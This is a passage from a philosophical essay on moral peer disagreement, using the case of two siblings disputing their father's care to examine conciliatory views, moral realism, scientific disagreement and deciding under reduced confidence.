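1. You have to set aside only the beliefs that are in dispute.
2. Even if the dispute includes many connected questions, you and your opponent still share many other moral beliefs.
3. You think these shared beliefs are true, so you have evidence that your opponent is good at judging moral questions.
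4. You therefore have independent reason to trust your opponent, and the conciliatory view requires you to revise.

Cosker-Rowland makes a similar point against both Elga and Vavova, and thinks it holds even when a disagreement, such as one about the moral status of animals, comes down to basic values.

The third step is questionable because many moral beliefs people share are easy ones, such as the belief that torturing people for fun is wrong, which almost everyone knows. Beth could be right about torture but a poor judge of abortion, just as two students who can both add single-digit numbers may not be equally good at calculus. Anna has better evidence about Ben. If they have also agreed about difficult family questions, such as when their father should stop driving, she has reason to trust him on the kind of question that now divides them.

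Fritz concludes that the conciliatory view would require us to revise some of the moral beliefs that seem most secure, and he counts this against the view. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, also find it natural to suppose that a rational person would often hold firm in moral disputes. But conciliation may endanger secure beliefs less than Fritz suggests. Küspert (2023), in *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism*, argues that it can protect us from moral scepticism, because only people who treat moral disagreement as a threat to their beliefs can also use moral agreement to support them. Anna can't rely on such agreement, since few people know enough about her father to have an opinion.

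### Weighing the evidence that someone is a peer

Philosophers usually stipulate that the people in their examples are peers. Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, thinks they have paid too little attention to how good a person's reasons are for believing that someone is a peer. He proposes that you compare those reasons with your reasons for thinking that the other person is mistaken. If they are about equally strong, you should substantially revise your moral belief or suspend judgment. If your reasons for thinking the other person is mistaken are much stronger, you may keep your moral belief and become less sure that they are a peer.

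On this proposal, you should revise your answer when your friend in the restaurant says $45 but not when she says $450, because your evidence that $450 is wrong is much stronger than your evidence that she is your equal at arithmetic. Fakhri counts only the reasons you are aware of when you take reasonable care, so you can't keep your answer just because you did the sum correctly.

He acknowledges that his answers to such cases match Elga's. Elga discusses a bill that you think comes to $28 each and your friend thinks comes to $280. Before doing the sum, you would presumably have thought that if your friend gave an answer that struck you as insane, you were very likely to be the one who was right. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has turned out to be wrong in about half of such disputes, you should again think the chances are even. This matters for moral disputes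 because people on both sides are often appalled by each other's opinions.

When applied to morality, Fakhri's proposal treats an ordinary disagreement about capital punishment differently from an extreme one about slavery. If a friend who has always seemed as sensible and decent as you disagrees with you about capital punishment, your reasons for thinking he is wrong are probably no stronger than your reasons for thinking he is a peer, so you should revise your belief. If he says instead that slavery is permissible, your reasons for thinking he is wrong are much stronger than any evidence you had of his good judgment. You may keep your belief and conclude that you were mistaken about him.

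A calculation helps to explain why comparing these reasons gives sensible results, even though someone can be a peer and still make a mistake. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that your friend is as reliable as you are on moral questions, and that if he isn't, he is right only half the time. Suppose also that you are right 90 per cent of the time about questions as hard as capital punishment, and that your errors are independent of his. When he disagrees with you, your confidence in your opinion should fall from 90 per cent to about 55 per cent, but you should still be 87 per cent sure that he is your equal. Now suppose you are right 99.99 per cent of the time about questions as easy as whether slavery is wrong. If he disagrees about that, your confidence should fall only to about 99.6 per cent, while the chance that he is your equal should fall below 1 per cent. An equal would hardly ever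 disagree with you about such an easy question, so the disagreement is strong evidence that he isn't one.

The result for the harder question could help Gowans only if Anna and Ben are each surer of their own reliability than of the other's. In that case, if Anna were 95 per cent sure that Ben was her equal, she could end up with a credence of 0.55 in her own verdict. Ben could do the same, and both would keep their verdicts. But if Anna allows the same 5 per cent chance that she is the unreliable one, her credence should fall to 0.5.

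Fakhri also denies that people rarely regard their moral opponents as peers. He counts many of his friends as equals on controversial moral questions. We usually know how intelligent and thoughtful our friends and relatives are, so we can judge them better than we can judge strangers. He adds that, beyond a certain level, extra intelligence may make no difference. A genius has no advantage over her competent college roommate in judging whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

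Fakhri advises people in this position to look for more evidence. He imagines two people, Sally and Mike, who know little about the philosophical debate over abortion and disagree about whether it is permissible. Sally then carefully reads Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known defence of abortion, while Mike watches television. They are no longer equally well informed, so Mike's disagreement no longer requires Sally to revise her view. If Mike reads the paper just as carefully and still disagrees, both should look for further evidence. Fakhri allows people to keep an opinion as a working hypothesis while they search. But if they keep searching diligently and still disagree, he thinks they are unlucky and should suspend judgment. Anna and Ben have already shared all their evidence, so they are close to that point.

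### What virtue changes

People often explain moral disagreement by pointing to faults in their opponents. Vavova quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's suggestion that many ethical disputes continue because someone has failed in nerve, sympathy, empathy or imagination, or because personal interests have distorted their judgment. If Ben expected to inherit their father's house and feared that care fees would use up its value, Anna would have reason to distrust his verdict without relying on her own reasoning about what was best for their father.

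If Ben is as virtuous as Anna, she can't explain their disagreement in this way. She also can't argue that he must be less virtuous because he wants to keep their father at home, since that assumes he is wrong. Some verdicts would count against his character. If he proposed locking their father in his bedroom every night so that nobody had to get up, Anna could reasonably wonder whether he was as kind as she had thought. But many kind people try to keep frail parents at home.

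Elga and Vavova would both apply the conciliatory view to moral disagreement between people who otherwise largely agree. Elga says that you may well regard a friend with a very similar basic outlook as a peer, and that if the two of you disagree, you should think your friend is as likely as you to be right. Vavova discusses friends who agree about many moral questions but disagree about euthanasia. Unless their dispute turns out to rest on non-moral facts or on some much deeper moral disagreement, she thinks they should suspend judgment. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence on hard moral questions is often unclear and a modest person should already be close to having no opinion.

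Denying that the other person is a peer therefore works best against strangers and political opponents, and worst against someone like Ben. Gowans's thesis is about people who are equally virtuous and are peers, so he needs the denial to work where it is weakest. A defender of his thesis has to explain why Anna may keep her verdict even though Ben is her peer.

### Whether good people judge hard cases well

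Ben's good character gives Anna reason to think he is honest and cares about their father. It is less clear that his character makes him a reliable judge of what to do. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton (2006) argues that kind, fair and responsible people can have a persistent tendency to handle certain moral problems badly.

In one of Morton's examples, a professor called Ruth has to tell a student, Sam, that he has passed an exam but that most of the examiners don't think he is suited to research. She means to be kind, but she tells him bluntly, tries to reassure him by mentioning law school, and then has to leave to teach a class. Sam falls into a dangerous depression. Things like this keep happening to Ruth, mainly when she has to balance someone's interests against her duties to an institution. She doesn't notice because she is so sure of her good intentions. In another example, Teresa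 withdraws her application for a promotion out of sympathy for a colleague, although she may have children to support and no other chance of promotion. Morton thinks this can be a moral mistake, because Teresa ought to consider her own interests too.

Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle. Some people with good balance and coordination still can't ride one because they can't combine these abilities in the right way. Similarly, someone may be good at imagining how other people feel, predicting consequences and understanding her own motives, but fail to combine these abilities when a particular kind of problem requires it.

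Morton considers the objection that competence is itself a virtue, so people like Ruth are not fully virtuous. This seems right if a virtuous person has practical wisdom by definition, since Ruth lacks some of the wisdom her job requires. But wisdom comes in degrees, and Morton thinks everyone will meet some situations they can't easily connect with anything they have dealt with before. Anna and Ben might be equally wise overall even if one of them is bad at the kind of problem they now face.

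Anna can't use this against Ben without evidence that he is the one who is bad at it. Ruth's example suggests that people may not notice such failings in themselves, and that responsibility can bring them out. This is a problem for the argument that Anna may hold firm because the decision is hers, since her responsibility might make her judgment worse, and Ben, who has no decision to make, might be better placed to notice. They could also both be wrong. Morton suspects that nearly all complex situations have better solutions than people normally find, and Anna and Ben may have overlooked a way to keep their father safe at home.

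Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, is more optimistic about virtuous people's judgment. He argues that a person's moral intuitions are only as reliable as the person is virtuous. He cites experimental evidence that in many fields people with more expertise have more reliable intuitions, and he sees no good reason to think morality is an exception. In his view, moral experts understand morality and can act on that understanding, which makes them virtuous. He concludes that philosophers should rely less on their own intuitions and aim for theories that fit what exemplary people say. He doesn't think moral philosophers are more likely than other people to be exemplary.

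If Arridge is right, Anna should give Ben's verdict more weight than that of a clever philosopher of ordinary character. But Ben should give Anna's verdict the same extra weight, so their expertise cancels out when they disagree. Their disagreement would also be awkward for Arridge's method, because a theory can't agree with two exemplary people who contradict each other.

Morton and Arridge disagree less than it might seem. Arridge's experts have moral understanding as well as good motives, so Morton could say that Ruth isn't one of them. The harder problem is telling who the experts are. As Cosker-Rowland explains, we can identify expert weather forecasters by checking their predictions, but some philosophers think we have no comparable way to check whose purely moral judgments have been right.

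### Peers who use different methods

Two people could be equally virtuous and still approach moral questions differently. Ben might begin with what he and Anna owe their father, and Anna with what is likely to happen to him. Baude and Doerfler hold that a judge should give significant weight only to colleagues who share her method, which suggests that Anna and Ben's different approaches could stop them from being peers.

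Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, objects that this test is too strict and dogmatically excludes opponents. He agrees that peers must have similar evidence, be similarly rational and share a method, but he interprets these requirements broadly. Suppose judges disagree about whether a law banning vehicles from a park covers bicycles. Even if they favour different theories, they all try to work out what the law is from its sources, such as statutes and moral principles, and Houghton thinks this is enough for them to share a method. He also thinks they need only have access to the same evidence, whereas on his reading Baude and Doerfler require them to rely on it. He argues that nobody would accept such a strict test in science.

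Anna and Ben both know about the promise, but Ben gives it much more weight. If peers had to rely on the same considerations, and not just have the same evidence, Anna could exclude Ben for weighing the promise differently, although that is what they disagree about. Houghton makes a similar objection to judges who dismiss their colleagues for using the wrong method. The choice of method is part of the dispute, so under independence a judge can't assume that hers is better. He thinks that if her peers are about evenly divided, she should suspend belief about what the law is and use her discretion to decide the case.

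Baude and Doerfler are right that people learn less from a disagreement they expected. But Anna shouldn't ignore Ben's verdict just because she always knew he took promises more seriously than she did, unless she had already lowered her confidence to allow for thoughtful people who weigh promises as he does.

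## How moral disagreement differs from factual disagreement

Conciliationists build their case on examples about restaurant bills, watches and weather forecasts, and then apply it to morality. Someone could accept their claims about these examples, and that Ben is Anna's peer, but still deny that Anna has to revise her moral belief. This position requires disagreement to count for less against moral beliefs than against factual ones.

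### The contrast and what could explain it

Fritz and McPherson begin with someone who judges that homosexuality is morally permissible. She knows that an enormous number of people, now and in the past, have judged otherwise, and she thinks many of them agree with her about all the relevant non-moral facts. It still seems reasonable for her to remain confident, though it wouldn't if she had worked out a tip in her head and many of her friends had got a different figure. Fritz and McPherson use "Asymmetry" for the claim that rationality often requires or permits people to be more steadfast in a pure moral disagreement than in an otherwise similar non-moral one. They don't endorse this claim, but they find it plausible enough to assume for the sake of argument and ask what would explain it.

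A moral disagreement is pure if it doesn't rest, even partly, on a disagreement about non-moral facts. Suppose two people disagree about whether to send Scarlet to prison, but only because they disagree about whether she killed a man. If one of them ought to become less sure that Scarlet did it, that person ought to become less sure about prison too. Asymmetry doesn't apply to a case like this. Many real disagreements are mixed, and Fritz and McPherson suggest that people will often have to conciliate somewhat in those because of the factual part.

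Anna and Ben's disagreement may well be mixed. They have the same information, but Anna may expect their father to settle into the care home within a month, while Ben expects him to be frightened for as long as he lives there. Asymmetry does not justify either sibling in remaining steadfast about these predictions. Their disagreement is pure only if it would persist once they agreed about what would happen to him in each place.

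Greater confidence does not explain why people may hold firm about homosexuality but not about a sum. Even if the woman at the restaurant had been extremely confident of her figure, she should still have lost confidence when her friends got a different one. Higher stakes do not explain it either. Fritz and McPherson imagine the friends doing the same calculation to find the code that will disarm a bomb, which will otherwise kill thousands of people. One of them gets 8.10 and many of the others get 8.20. She has no more right to be sure of her answer than she had when only a tip depended on it.

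However, the woman at the restaurant has good reason to think that her friends are as good at arithmetic as she is, while she has no such evidence about the moral judgment of the millions of people who disapprove of homosexuality. An argument by Kieran Setiya has the same weakness. Setiya imagines a community of people who are as intelligent as we are and share all our non-moral beliefs, but who think we should brutally kill innocent people for the pleasure of the many. We should condemn these people and not defer to them, and Setiya concludes that the conciliatory view is wrong about morality even if it is right about everything else. Cosker-Rowland replies that sharing our non-moral beliefs does not make them our peers about morality.

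A fair test of Asymmetry would compare a moral disagreement with a factual one in which people had equally good reason to regard each other as peers. Anna has known Ben all her life and respects his judgment about family matters. When he disagrees with her about such a matter, her right to remain as confident as before is much less obvious than someone's right to remain confident that homosexuality is permissible when others deny it.

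Other philosophers argue that we never have to take people's purely moral opinions into account, because doing so would violate our autonomy or keep us from understanding why right actions are right. Like the argument from role, this argument may give Anna a reason not to adopt Ben's verdict merely because it is his, but it gives her no reason to stay sure of her own. Cosker-Rowland thinks becoming less confident can even be a first step towards understanding a moral question better.

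### Whether there is anything to be wrong about

Moral realists think that moral claims describe facts that don't vary with the speaker, and that some of these claims are true. Anti-realists deny this, and they seem to have an easy explanation of Asymmetry. When a friend gets a different total for the bill, her answer is evidence that you are unreliable about a mathematical fact. If there are no objective moral facts, disagreement can't be evidence that you are unreliable about them. Fritz and McPherson call this the Simple Diagnosis, and note that Mark Kalderon and Sarah McGrath have defended something similar. If the diagnosis is right, Asymmetry is evidence against moral realism, and Anna and Ben can both keep their views because neither has got a fact wrong.

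Fritz and McPherson reply that the explanation works only for crude forms of anti-realism. Suppose that to judge an action wrong is just to have a certain bad feeling about it. Few if any standards of rationality apply to such feelings, so you don't have to change yours because other people's are different. But then it wouldn't be irrational to become much *more* confident of a moral judgment after learning that most people reject it. It also isn't clear why it would be irrational to judge both that kissing is wrong and that it isn't. A plausible theory has to explain why these responses are irrational, so it can't exempt moral judgments from rational standards altogether.

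Anti-realism also has to explain the thought that one might be mistaken. Fritz and McPherson imagine a utilitarian called Ulf, who admits that his moral theory could be wrong. An anti-realist can say that Ulf thinks he might give up utilitarianism if he knew more arguments, had a better imagination and held more coherent beliefs, and that he is willing to give it up in that case. This describes his doubt without mentioning moral facts. But Ulf may also think that a person could reason perfectly and still be wrong about morality, and that this might be true of him. Reasonable people have such thoughts, and it is controversial whether anti-realists can explain what they mean. If anti-realists can, then disagreement can be evidence that Ulf has made this kind of mistake, and he has the same reason to lose confidence as someone who adds up a bill and learns that another person got a different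 total.

Other anti-realists compare moral words to "here", which refers to different places depending on who is speaking. On the simplest version, when Anna says that leaving her father at home is wrong, she is only reporting her own attitude. She then has no reason to revise her view, because Ben's attitude isn't evidence about hers. But then she and Ben aren't disagreeing, just as two people aren't disagreeing when each says where they live.

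Anti-realists can still treat the disagreement as genuine, but doing so tends to undermine their explanation of why Anna can ignore Ben. Perhaps moral claims are often about the standards of the speakers' society. Anna and Ben would then be talking about the same standards, and Ben might understand them better than she does. Or perhaps people who disagree about morality are really arguing about how to use moral words, as two people who know Jane's height might argue about whether to call her tall. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. But if Anna learned that almost every moral thinker she respected rejected her standard for calling things wrong, she would have reason to doubt that it was the one to use, and would then have to doubt the verdicts that depended on it. Fritz and McPherson don't claim to have ruled out every anti-realist explanation, but they do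 show that Anna can't justify ignoring Ben just by denying that there are objective moral facts.

David Enoch argues in the opposite direction, from people's firmness in moral disputes to moral realism. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other see a film, they should compromise. If they disagree about how to get somewhere, and one of them knows the way better, she doesn't have to settle it by tossing a coin. Enoch thinks that moral conflicts resemble the disagreement about the route, which is what we would expect if they were about facts.

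Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, reply that whether someone should compromise depends on how important it is for them to get their way. They imagine two friends who plan to do some volunteering together. One thinks it would be morally better to help a film society, and the other prefers an organisation that gives tennis lessons to troubled young people. Their disagreement is moral but minor, and refusing to compromise on it would be as unreasonable as refusing to compromise on how to spend a free afternoon. In another example, Jack and Jill share their evening meals, and Jack wants to start eating shrimp. Manne and Sobel think Jill may refuse whether she believes eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting, since it is important for people to have a veto over what they eat.

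These examples are about how people should behave when they want different things. Importance may well be a reason to hold out in such conflicts, but the example of the bomb shows that it isn't a reason to be confident. Enoch's argument doesn't justify Anna in standing firm against a peer either. He defends standing firm about facts when one person is right and has better grounds than the other, and he allows that people with equally good grounds should sometimes compromise.

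### Whether standing firm can be rational because it is good

Fritz and McPherson tentatively suggest a different explanation of Asymmetry. Suppose someone learns how many people condemn homosexuality, suspends judgment about it, and lets her doubts affect her friendships and her politics. Fritz and McPherson think this would be "morally awful", whether or not it would be rational. More generally, letting prevailing opinion sway one's moral commitments often seems to be a vice. If the morally good response to a disagreement is also the rational one, this would explain why people may hold firm about morality but not about arithmetic. Realists and anti-realists could both accept this explanation, because both can agree that steadfastness is sometimes good.

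A sceptic might say that we see it is good to stand firm about homosexuality and mistakenly conclude that doing so is rational. Fritz and McPherson can't rule this out, but point out that the sceptic needs an independent reason to distrust our judgment about such cases. The sceptic's view also implies that people sometimes have to choose between being good and being rational, which many would find hard to accept. Someone could try to avoid the choice by suspending judgment while continuing to act and feel as before, but then her attitudes wouldn't fit together.

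The suggestion doesn't extend easily to Anna and Ben. It wouldn't be awful for Anna to suspend judgment about whether her father should go into care, and many people would think better of her for admitting that she wasn't sure. The example also depends on homosexuality being permissible. Few people who think it is permissible would admire someone for refusing to reconsider the belief that it is wrong. If standing firm is good only when one is right, at most one of the siblings has this reason to do so, and neither can tell which.

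A more general problem is that a moral reason for holding a belief may not make the belief rational. *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind* (Fritz 2020) gives the example of a demon who will donate a million dollars to a good charity if you come to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even. You would have a strong moral reason to get yourself to believe this, but no evidence that it was true. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, because it doesn't make the belief any more rational in the sense that matters here. If the goodness of standing firm is also a reason of the wrong kind, it can't explain Asymmetry.

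Some philosophers think moral considerations can affect rational belief in a more respectable way. They defend moral encroachment, the view that whether you know something or are justified in believing it can depend partly on moral considerations, including some that have no bearing on whether it is true. For example, you might need better evidence to believe that a colleague stole money than to believe that he borrowed your pen, because acting on the first belief could seriously harm him. Fritz accepts a moderate version, on which the moral features of people's actions and options matter. He rejects a radical version, on which the moral goodness or badness of the belief itself matters, because he thinks it can't properly connect a belief's moral badness to its chance of being false. The suggestion that suspending judgment would itself be morally bad looks closer to the radical version, although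 Fritz and McPherson take no position on exactly how morality affects rationality.

Under the moderate version, if wrongly moving her father would do him lasting harm, Anna may need more evidence than usual before she can rationally believe that she should move him. Ben may also need more evidence, since leaving their father at home could be dangerous.

Other philosophers reject moral encroachment. Stephanie Leary argues that the practical considerations in such cases may give people only the wrong kind of reasons for withholding belief, so that they ought to withhold it all things considered but aren't epistemically required to. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, think that practical considerations can shift a threshold for belief without changing what the evidence justifies. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue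 that complete harmony between moral and epistemic demands is implausible. If they are right, the conflict Fritz and McPherson hoped to avoid may sometimes occur.

Even if morality affects how confident Anna has to be before she can believe something outright, that wouldn't determine how confident she should be. Suppose her evidence, including Ben's disagreement, supports a credence of 0.5 that her father should go into care. Lowering the threshold for belief from 0.9 to 0.7 wouldn't entitle her to believe that he should. A threshold of 0.5 would, but it would equally entitle her to believe that he should not.

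### The quasi-realist explanation

In *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, Chamberlain (2022) defends an anti-realist explanation that is subtler than the Simple Diagnosis. It relies on quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn's theory that moral judgments fundamentally express attitudes such as disapproval, but that we can still properly talk about moral truths, facts and mistakes. On this view, saying "It is true that torture is wrong" is just saying that torture is wrong, which expresses disapproval of torture.

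Chamberlain first compares how people respond to disagreement about mathematics and about morality. Some realists claim that we know basic moral truths in much the same way as mathematical ones. But people who find the axiom of choice, an assumption in set theory, intuitively plausible often become less sure of it when they learn that many others think it has implausible consequences. By contrast, people who believe that women should have the same career opportunities as men don't usually waver because many others disagree. Chamberlain thinks realists who rely on the comparison with mathematics need to explain this difference, though he doesn't think it refutes them.

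Chamberlain then argues that quasi-realism shows why such firmness can be rational. According to quasi-realists, when you doubt a moral belief, you are asking whether it would survive the kinds of reflection that you approve of or ought to approve of. Disagreement alone needn't suggest that it wouldn't. Chamberlain imagines a man who thinks that homosexuality is wrong, although he agrees that it is harmless and that trying to prevent it does harm. We can easily understand him if we suppose that he doesn't care about the harm as we do. Chamberlain compares him with a woman who accepts all the evidence that the Earth is round but believes that it is flat. We can make sense of her only by supposing that she has made a mistake by her own standards, which must be roughly the same as ours.

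Chamberlain thinks that if millions of people agreed with this woman, we would have to take their disagreement with us as a sign that we had misunderstood the evidence. But if millions of people agree with the man, we can conclude that their moral standards are defective, and their number gives us no reason to become less confident.

Conciliationists will object that this breaks the rule of independence, because we are using our own moral standards to reject those of the people who disagree with us, and they could reject ours in the same way. Chamberlain would answer that we have no other way to evaluate moral beliefs. Even so, the explanation may not require quasi-realism, since a realist could also say that the man is a bad judge of moral facts because he doesn't care enough about harm. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that one group of realists can copy quasi-realist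 moves to answer the charge that their view makes conflicting judgments both true. Those realists might also be able to use Chamberlain's explanation.

In any case, it doesn't apply well to Ben. He cares about his father's safety, just as Anna cares about the promise, so she can't explain his verdict by saying he lacks some moral concern. Chamberlain himself thinks we should often listen to people who disagree with us, even when we start out very confident, because their way of thinking about morality may be better than ours.

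### Disagreement among scientists

Asymmetry contrasts moral disagreements with factual ones, but factual disagreements also differ from each other. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) observe that many philosophers of science approve of researchers who stick to their theories when their peers disagree, while many epistemologists think peers should conciliate. They suggest this is partly because the two groups have different examples in mind. If two friends with equally good eyesight disagree about whether a distant car they saw was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and they can't look again, both should become less sure. If two research teams disagree about what causes a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own explanation until there is more evidence.

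Cocchiaro and Trpin's main example is a disagreement early in the COVID-19 pandemic between the epidemiologists Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke about what proportion of infected people would die and whether severe restrictions would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. The two had roughly the same data, at first mainly from China and Italy, and seem to have been peers. A permissivist might say that the data made both opinions reasonable, but Cocchiaro and Trpin reply that the disagreement was still evidence that one of the two epidemiologists was less accurate. Ferguson also said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but in April 2020 it was hard to know what most of them thought. Those he knew may also have shared his background, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

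Cocchiaro and Trpin nevertheless think scientists face real pressure to stand firm. Joseph Priestley continued to defend the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, despite strong evidence against it. People like him can help a scientific community by keeping alternatives under discussion, since a community that agrees too quickly may settle on a false theory. Cocchiaro and Trpin think conciliation is often more appropriate when further inquiry is unlikely to change anything, and steadfastness when people expect new evidence. They also think it matters whether the community would benefit from a variety of approaches and how urgently someone has to act. They don't think any formula can settle which consideration should prevail.

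Most of these benefits come from working on a theory, which doesn't require believing it. A scientist could think her theory had an even chance of being true and still spend five years testing it. Cocchiaro and Trpin partly accept this point. They allow that a steadfast scientist may be at fault as an individual even if the community benefits, though they think Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational. They add that standing firm can do harm when policy depends on the answer, and cite research suggesting that stricter measures would have reduced the human toll of the pandemic in Sweden.

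Anna and Ben can still gather evidence about how their father would cope in care, for example by arranging a short stay, so they have some reason to keep both possibilities open, and Ben has reason to keep looking for ways to make the house safer. But they wouldn't learn from a short stay how much the promise matters. If they have already considered every argument about that, this part of their disagreement is more like the one about the car. The cases where Asymmetry allows people to stand firm are therefore the ones where the comparison with science supports it least, unless further moral reflection can do for Anna and Ben what further evidence does for scientists.

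### Disagreement and moral objectivity

An older argument concerns the nature of morality itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces it to Sextus Empiricus, who observed that what one person thinks good another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The best-known modern version is J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity. Mackie pointed out that moral codes vary widely between societies and periods. He thought scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that most societies have a badly distorted view of objective values.

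As the entry notes, Mackie's explanation doesn't imply that there are no moral facts. People might approve of monogamy out of habit even if there were a fact about whether it was right. To show that there are none, the argument needs a further premise, such as that if there were moral facts, people in favourable conditions would come to agree about them. Philosophers who use this premise look for "radical" disagreements, which would persist even if everyone were as well informed, unbiased and reflective as people can be.

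It is hard to show that any actual disagreement is radical. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, in which a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. John Doris and his colleagues suggest that this moral difference might persist in ideal conditions, since it doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts. Realists can reply that the people involved may not have reflected on their moral beliefs systematically enough. They can also argue that many other moral disagreements come from self-interest, prejudice or different beliefs about non-moral facts, and that a few moral questions have no determinate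 answer.

Another objection is that the argument may apply too widely. Philosophers also disagree persistently about free will and about whether numbers exist, but few would conclude that there are no facts about these things. If disagreement were enough to show that a subject had no facts, disagreement about the argument itself might show that there was no fact about whether it was good.

Gowans suggests that his defence of standing firm involves rather different considerations from discussions of arguments from disagreement against moral facts. One difference is the kind of disagreement that matters. Mackie's argument depends on how best to explain moral differences between societies and groups, and later versions depend on whether disagreement would persist in ideal conditions. Anna only needs to know how to respond to Ben, and they can be peers without being in ideal conditions. If both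 were equally tired, their disagreement could give each reason to lose confidence, even if it would disappear after a good night's sleep. But a disagreement that disappeared so easily would be no evidence against moral facts.

The conclusions differ too. The conciliatory view may imply that Anna isn't justified in believing her verdict now, but it doesn't imply that the verdict is false or that she could never find out whether it is true. Richard Feldman calls the resulting doubt "a kind of contingent real-world skepticism". This doubt also covers only the moral beliefs on which peers disagree. Gowans can therefore defend standing firm without denying that morality is objective. An anti-realist who showed that morality isn't objective wouldn't have refuted him, since whether Anna and Ben have to revise would still be an open question.

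## Whether a decision can stand when confidence in it falls

We can see that the baseball manager replaced the pitcher after hearing his coach out, but not how confident he still was. He might have kept his decision while going from near certainty to thinking it was barely the better choice. His example would then support Gowans's thesis less than it seems to, since that thesis is about judgments.

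### Disagreeing about what to believe and what to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Jop and Dop, who are dating. They disagree about whether it is harder to get top grades in economics or in philosophy, and about whether to move in together this summer. They could leave the first question open for the rest of their lives, but not the second, because by the end of the summer they will either have moved in together or not.

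Laksha, the doctor whose colleagues can't say whether surgery or medication is better for her patient, is in the same position. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to either operate or not.

Rewording the question doesn't remove this difference. Instead of disagreeing about whether to operate, the doctors could disagree about the claim "Laksha should operate", and she could suspend judgment about that. The entry recommends this rewording because it lets philosophers treat every disagreement as a disagreement about a claim, but it adds that someone still has to choose what to do. Laksha may be right to say "I don't know whether I should operate", but she still has to decide whether to do it.

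According to the entry, "I should do it", "we should do it" and "it is the best thing for us to do" also mean different things. Laksha may have no idea which treatment is best and still know what she should do today. If she can stop the medication next week but can't undo an operation, it makes sense to try the medication first.

### How far confidence can fall

Suppose, for example, that wrongly moving Anna's father would be a loss of 10, on some scale of how bad the result would be, and wrongly leaving him at home would be a loss of 6. Let p be Anna's credence that care is right for him. The expected loss from each choice is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability of that mistake, which is 10(1 − p) for moving him and 6p for leaving him. Moving him is better when 10(1 − p) is less than 6p, which is when p is above 10/16, or 0.625.

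Anna starts with a credence of 0.8 that care is right, so moving him has an expected harm of 2 and leaving him at home 4.8. If Ben's disagreement lowers her credence to 0.65, the figures become 3.5 and 3.9, and she should still move him. If it lowers her credence to 0.5, they become 5 and 3, and she should leave him at home. The equal weight view would bring them both to 0.5 if Ben started at 0.2. Ben would then get his way because, at even odds, they should choose the option that does less harm if it is wrong, even though neither of them would have come to think his judgment better than hers.

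A decision can therefore stand even when someone no longer holds the judgment that supported it. If wrongly moving her father would cost only 4, Anna should move him whenever her credence was above 0.4. At 0.5 she would have no opinion about whether care was right, but she should still move him, and an observer might think that Ben hadn't influenced her at all. With the original costs, she shouldn't move him at 0.6 even though she would still think that care was probably right, just as someone might leave a mushroom alone while thinking it was probably edible.

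Anna and Ben could also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Ben might think that breaking the promise for nothing would be so bad that he rates wrongly moving their father at 15. He would then agree to the move only if his credence that care was right were above about 0.71. If he and Anna both had a credence of 0.65, they would still choose differently. A conciliationist would say that they are also peers about how bad the mistakes would be, and should become less sure of their ratings.

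Losing confidence can also make a third option the best one. Suppose they could pay a carer to stay overnight, at a cost of 2.5 whichever of them is right, because the arrangement is expensive and only partly safe. If Anna's credence that her father should move is 0.8, she should still prefer moving him, with an expected cost of 2. If it falls to 0.65, she should hire the carer, although she would still prefer moving him to leaving him at home without one. The carer is the best choice for anyone whose credence is between about 0.42 and 0.75.

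### Accepting a claim without believing it

According to Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement* (2010), philosophers should ask about acceptance when a peer disagrees, rather than whether to keep or suspend a belief, because people can't believe things at will. To believe a claim is to feel that it is so, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action. In her imagined example, a frog frightened her as a child, and she still can't help feeling that frogs are dangerous. She lets her toddler wade in a frog pond anyway, because she accepts that frogs are harmless.

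Elgin thinks that refusing to accept anything peers dispute would hinder inquiry. In her example, the palaeontologists Jack and Jill disagree about whether the Neanderthals simply died out. If Jack stops accepting that they did, he can't use the claim in his reasoning. His peers also disagree about how Neanderthals made tools, how they lived together and how well they resisted disease, so he would soon have very few premises left. Elgin thinks that when the evidence is unclear, inquiry may go better if both sides keep accepting their own views. For example, we may never find out whether a purely material account of the mind can explain consciousness unless some people accept one and develop it as fully as they can.

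She limits this to people who know the subject well. Her characters Bill and Beth, who know almost nothing about economics, disagree about whether Liberia's dependence on American currency weakens the dollar. Nobody benefits if they persist, and both should suspend judgment.

One might object that researchers could get the same benefits by exploring a theory without accepting it. In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay replies by citing a study by Nemeth and colleagues, in which groups with genuine dissenters performed better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. This result suggests that pretending to disagree isn't enough. But genuine dissenters presumably believe what they say, so the study may support keeping the belief as much as it supports accepting a claim without believing it.

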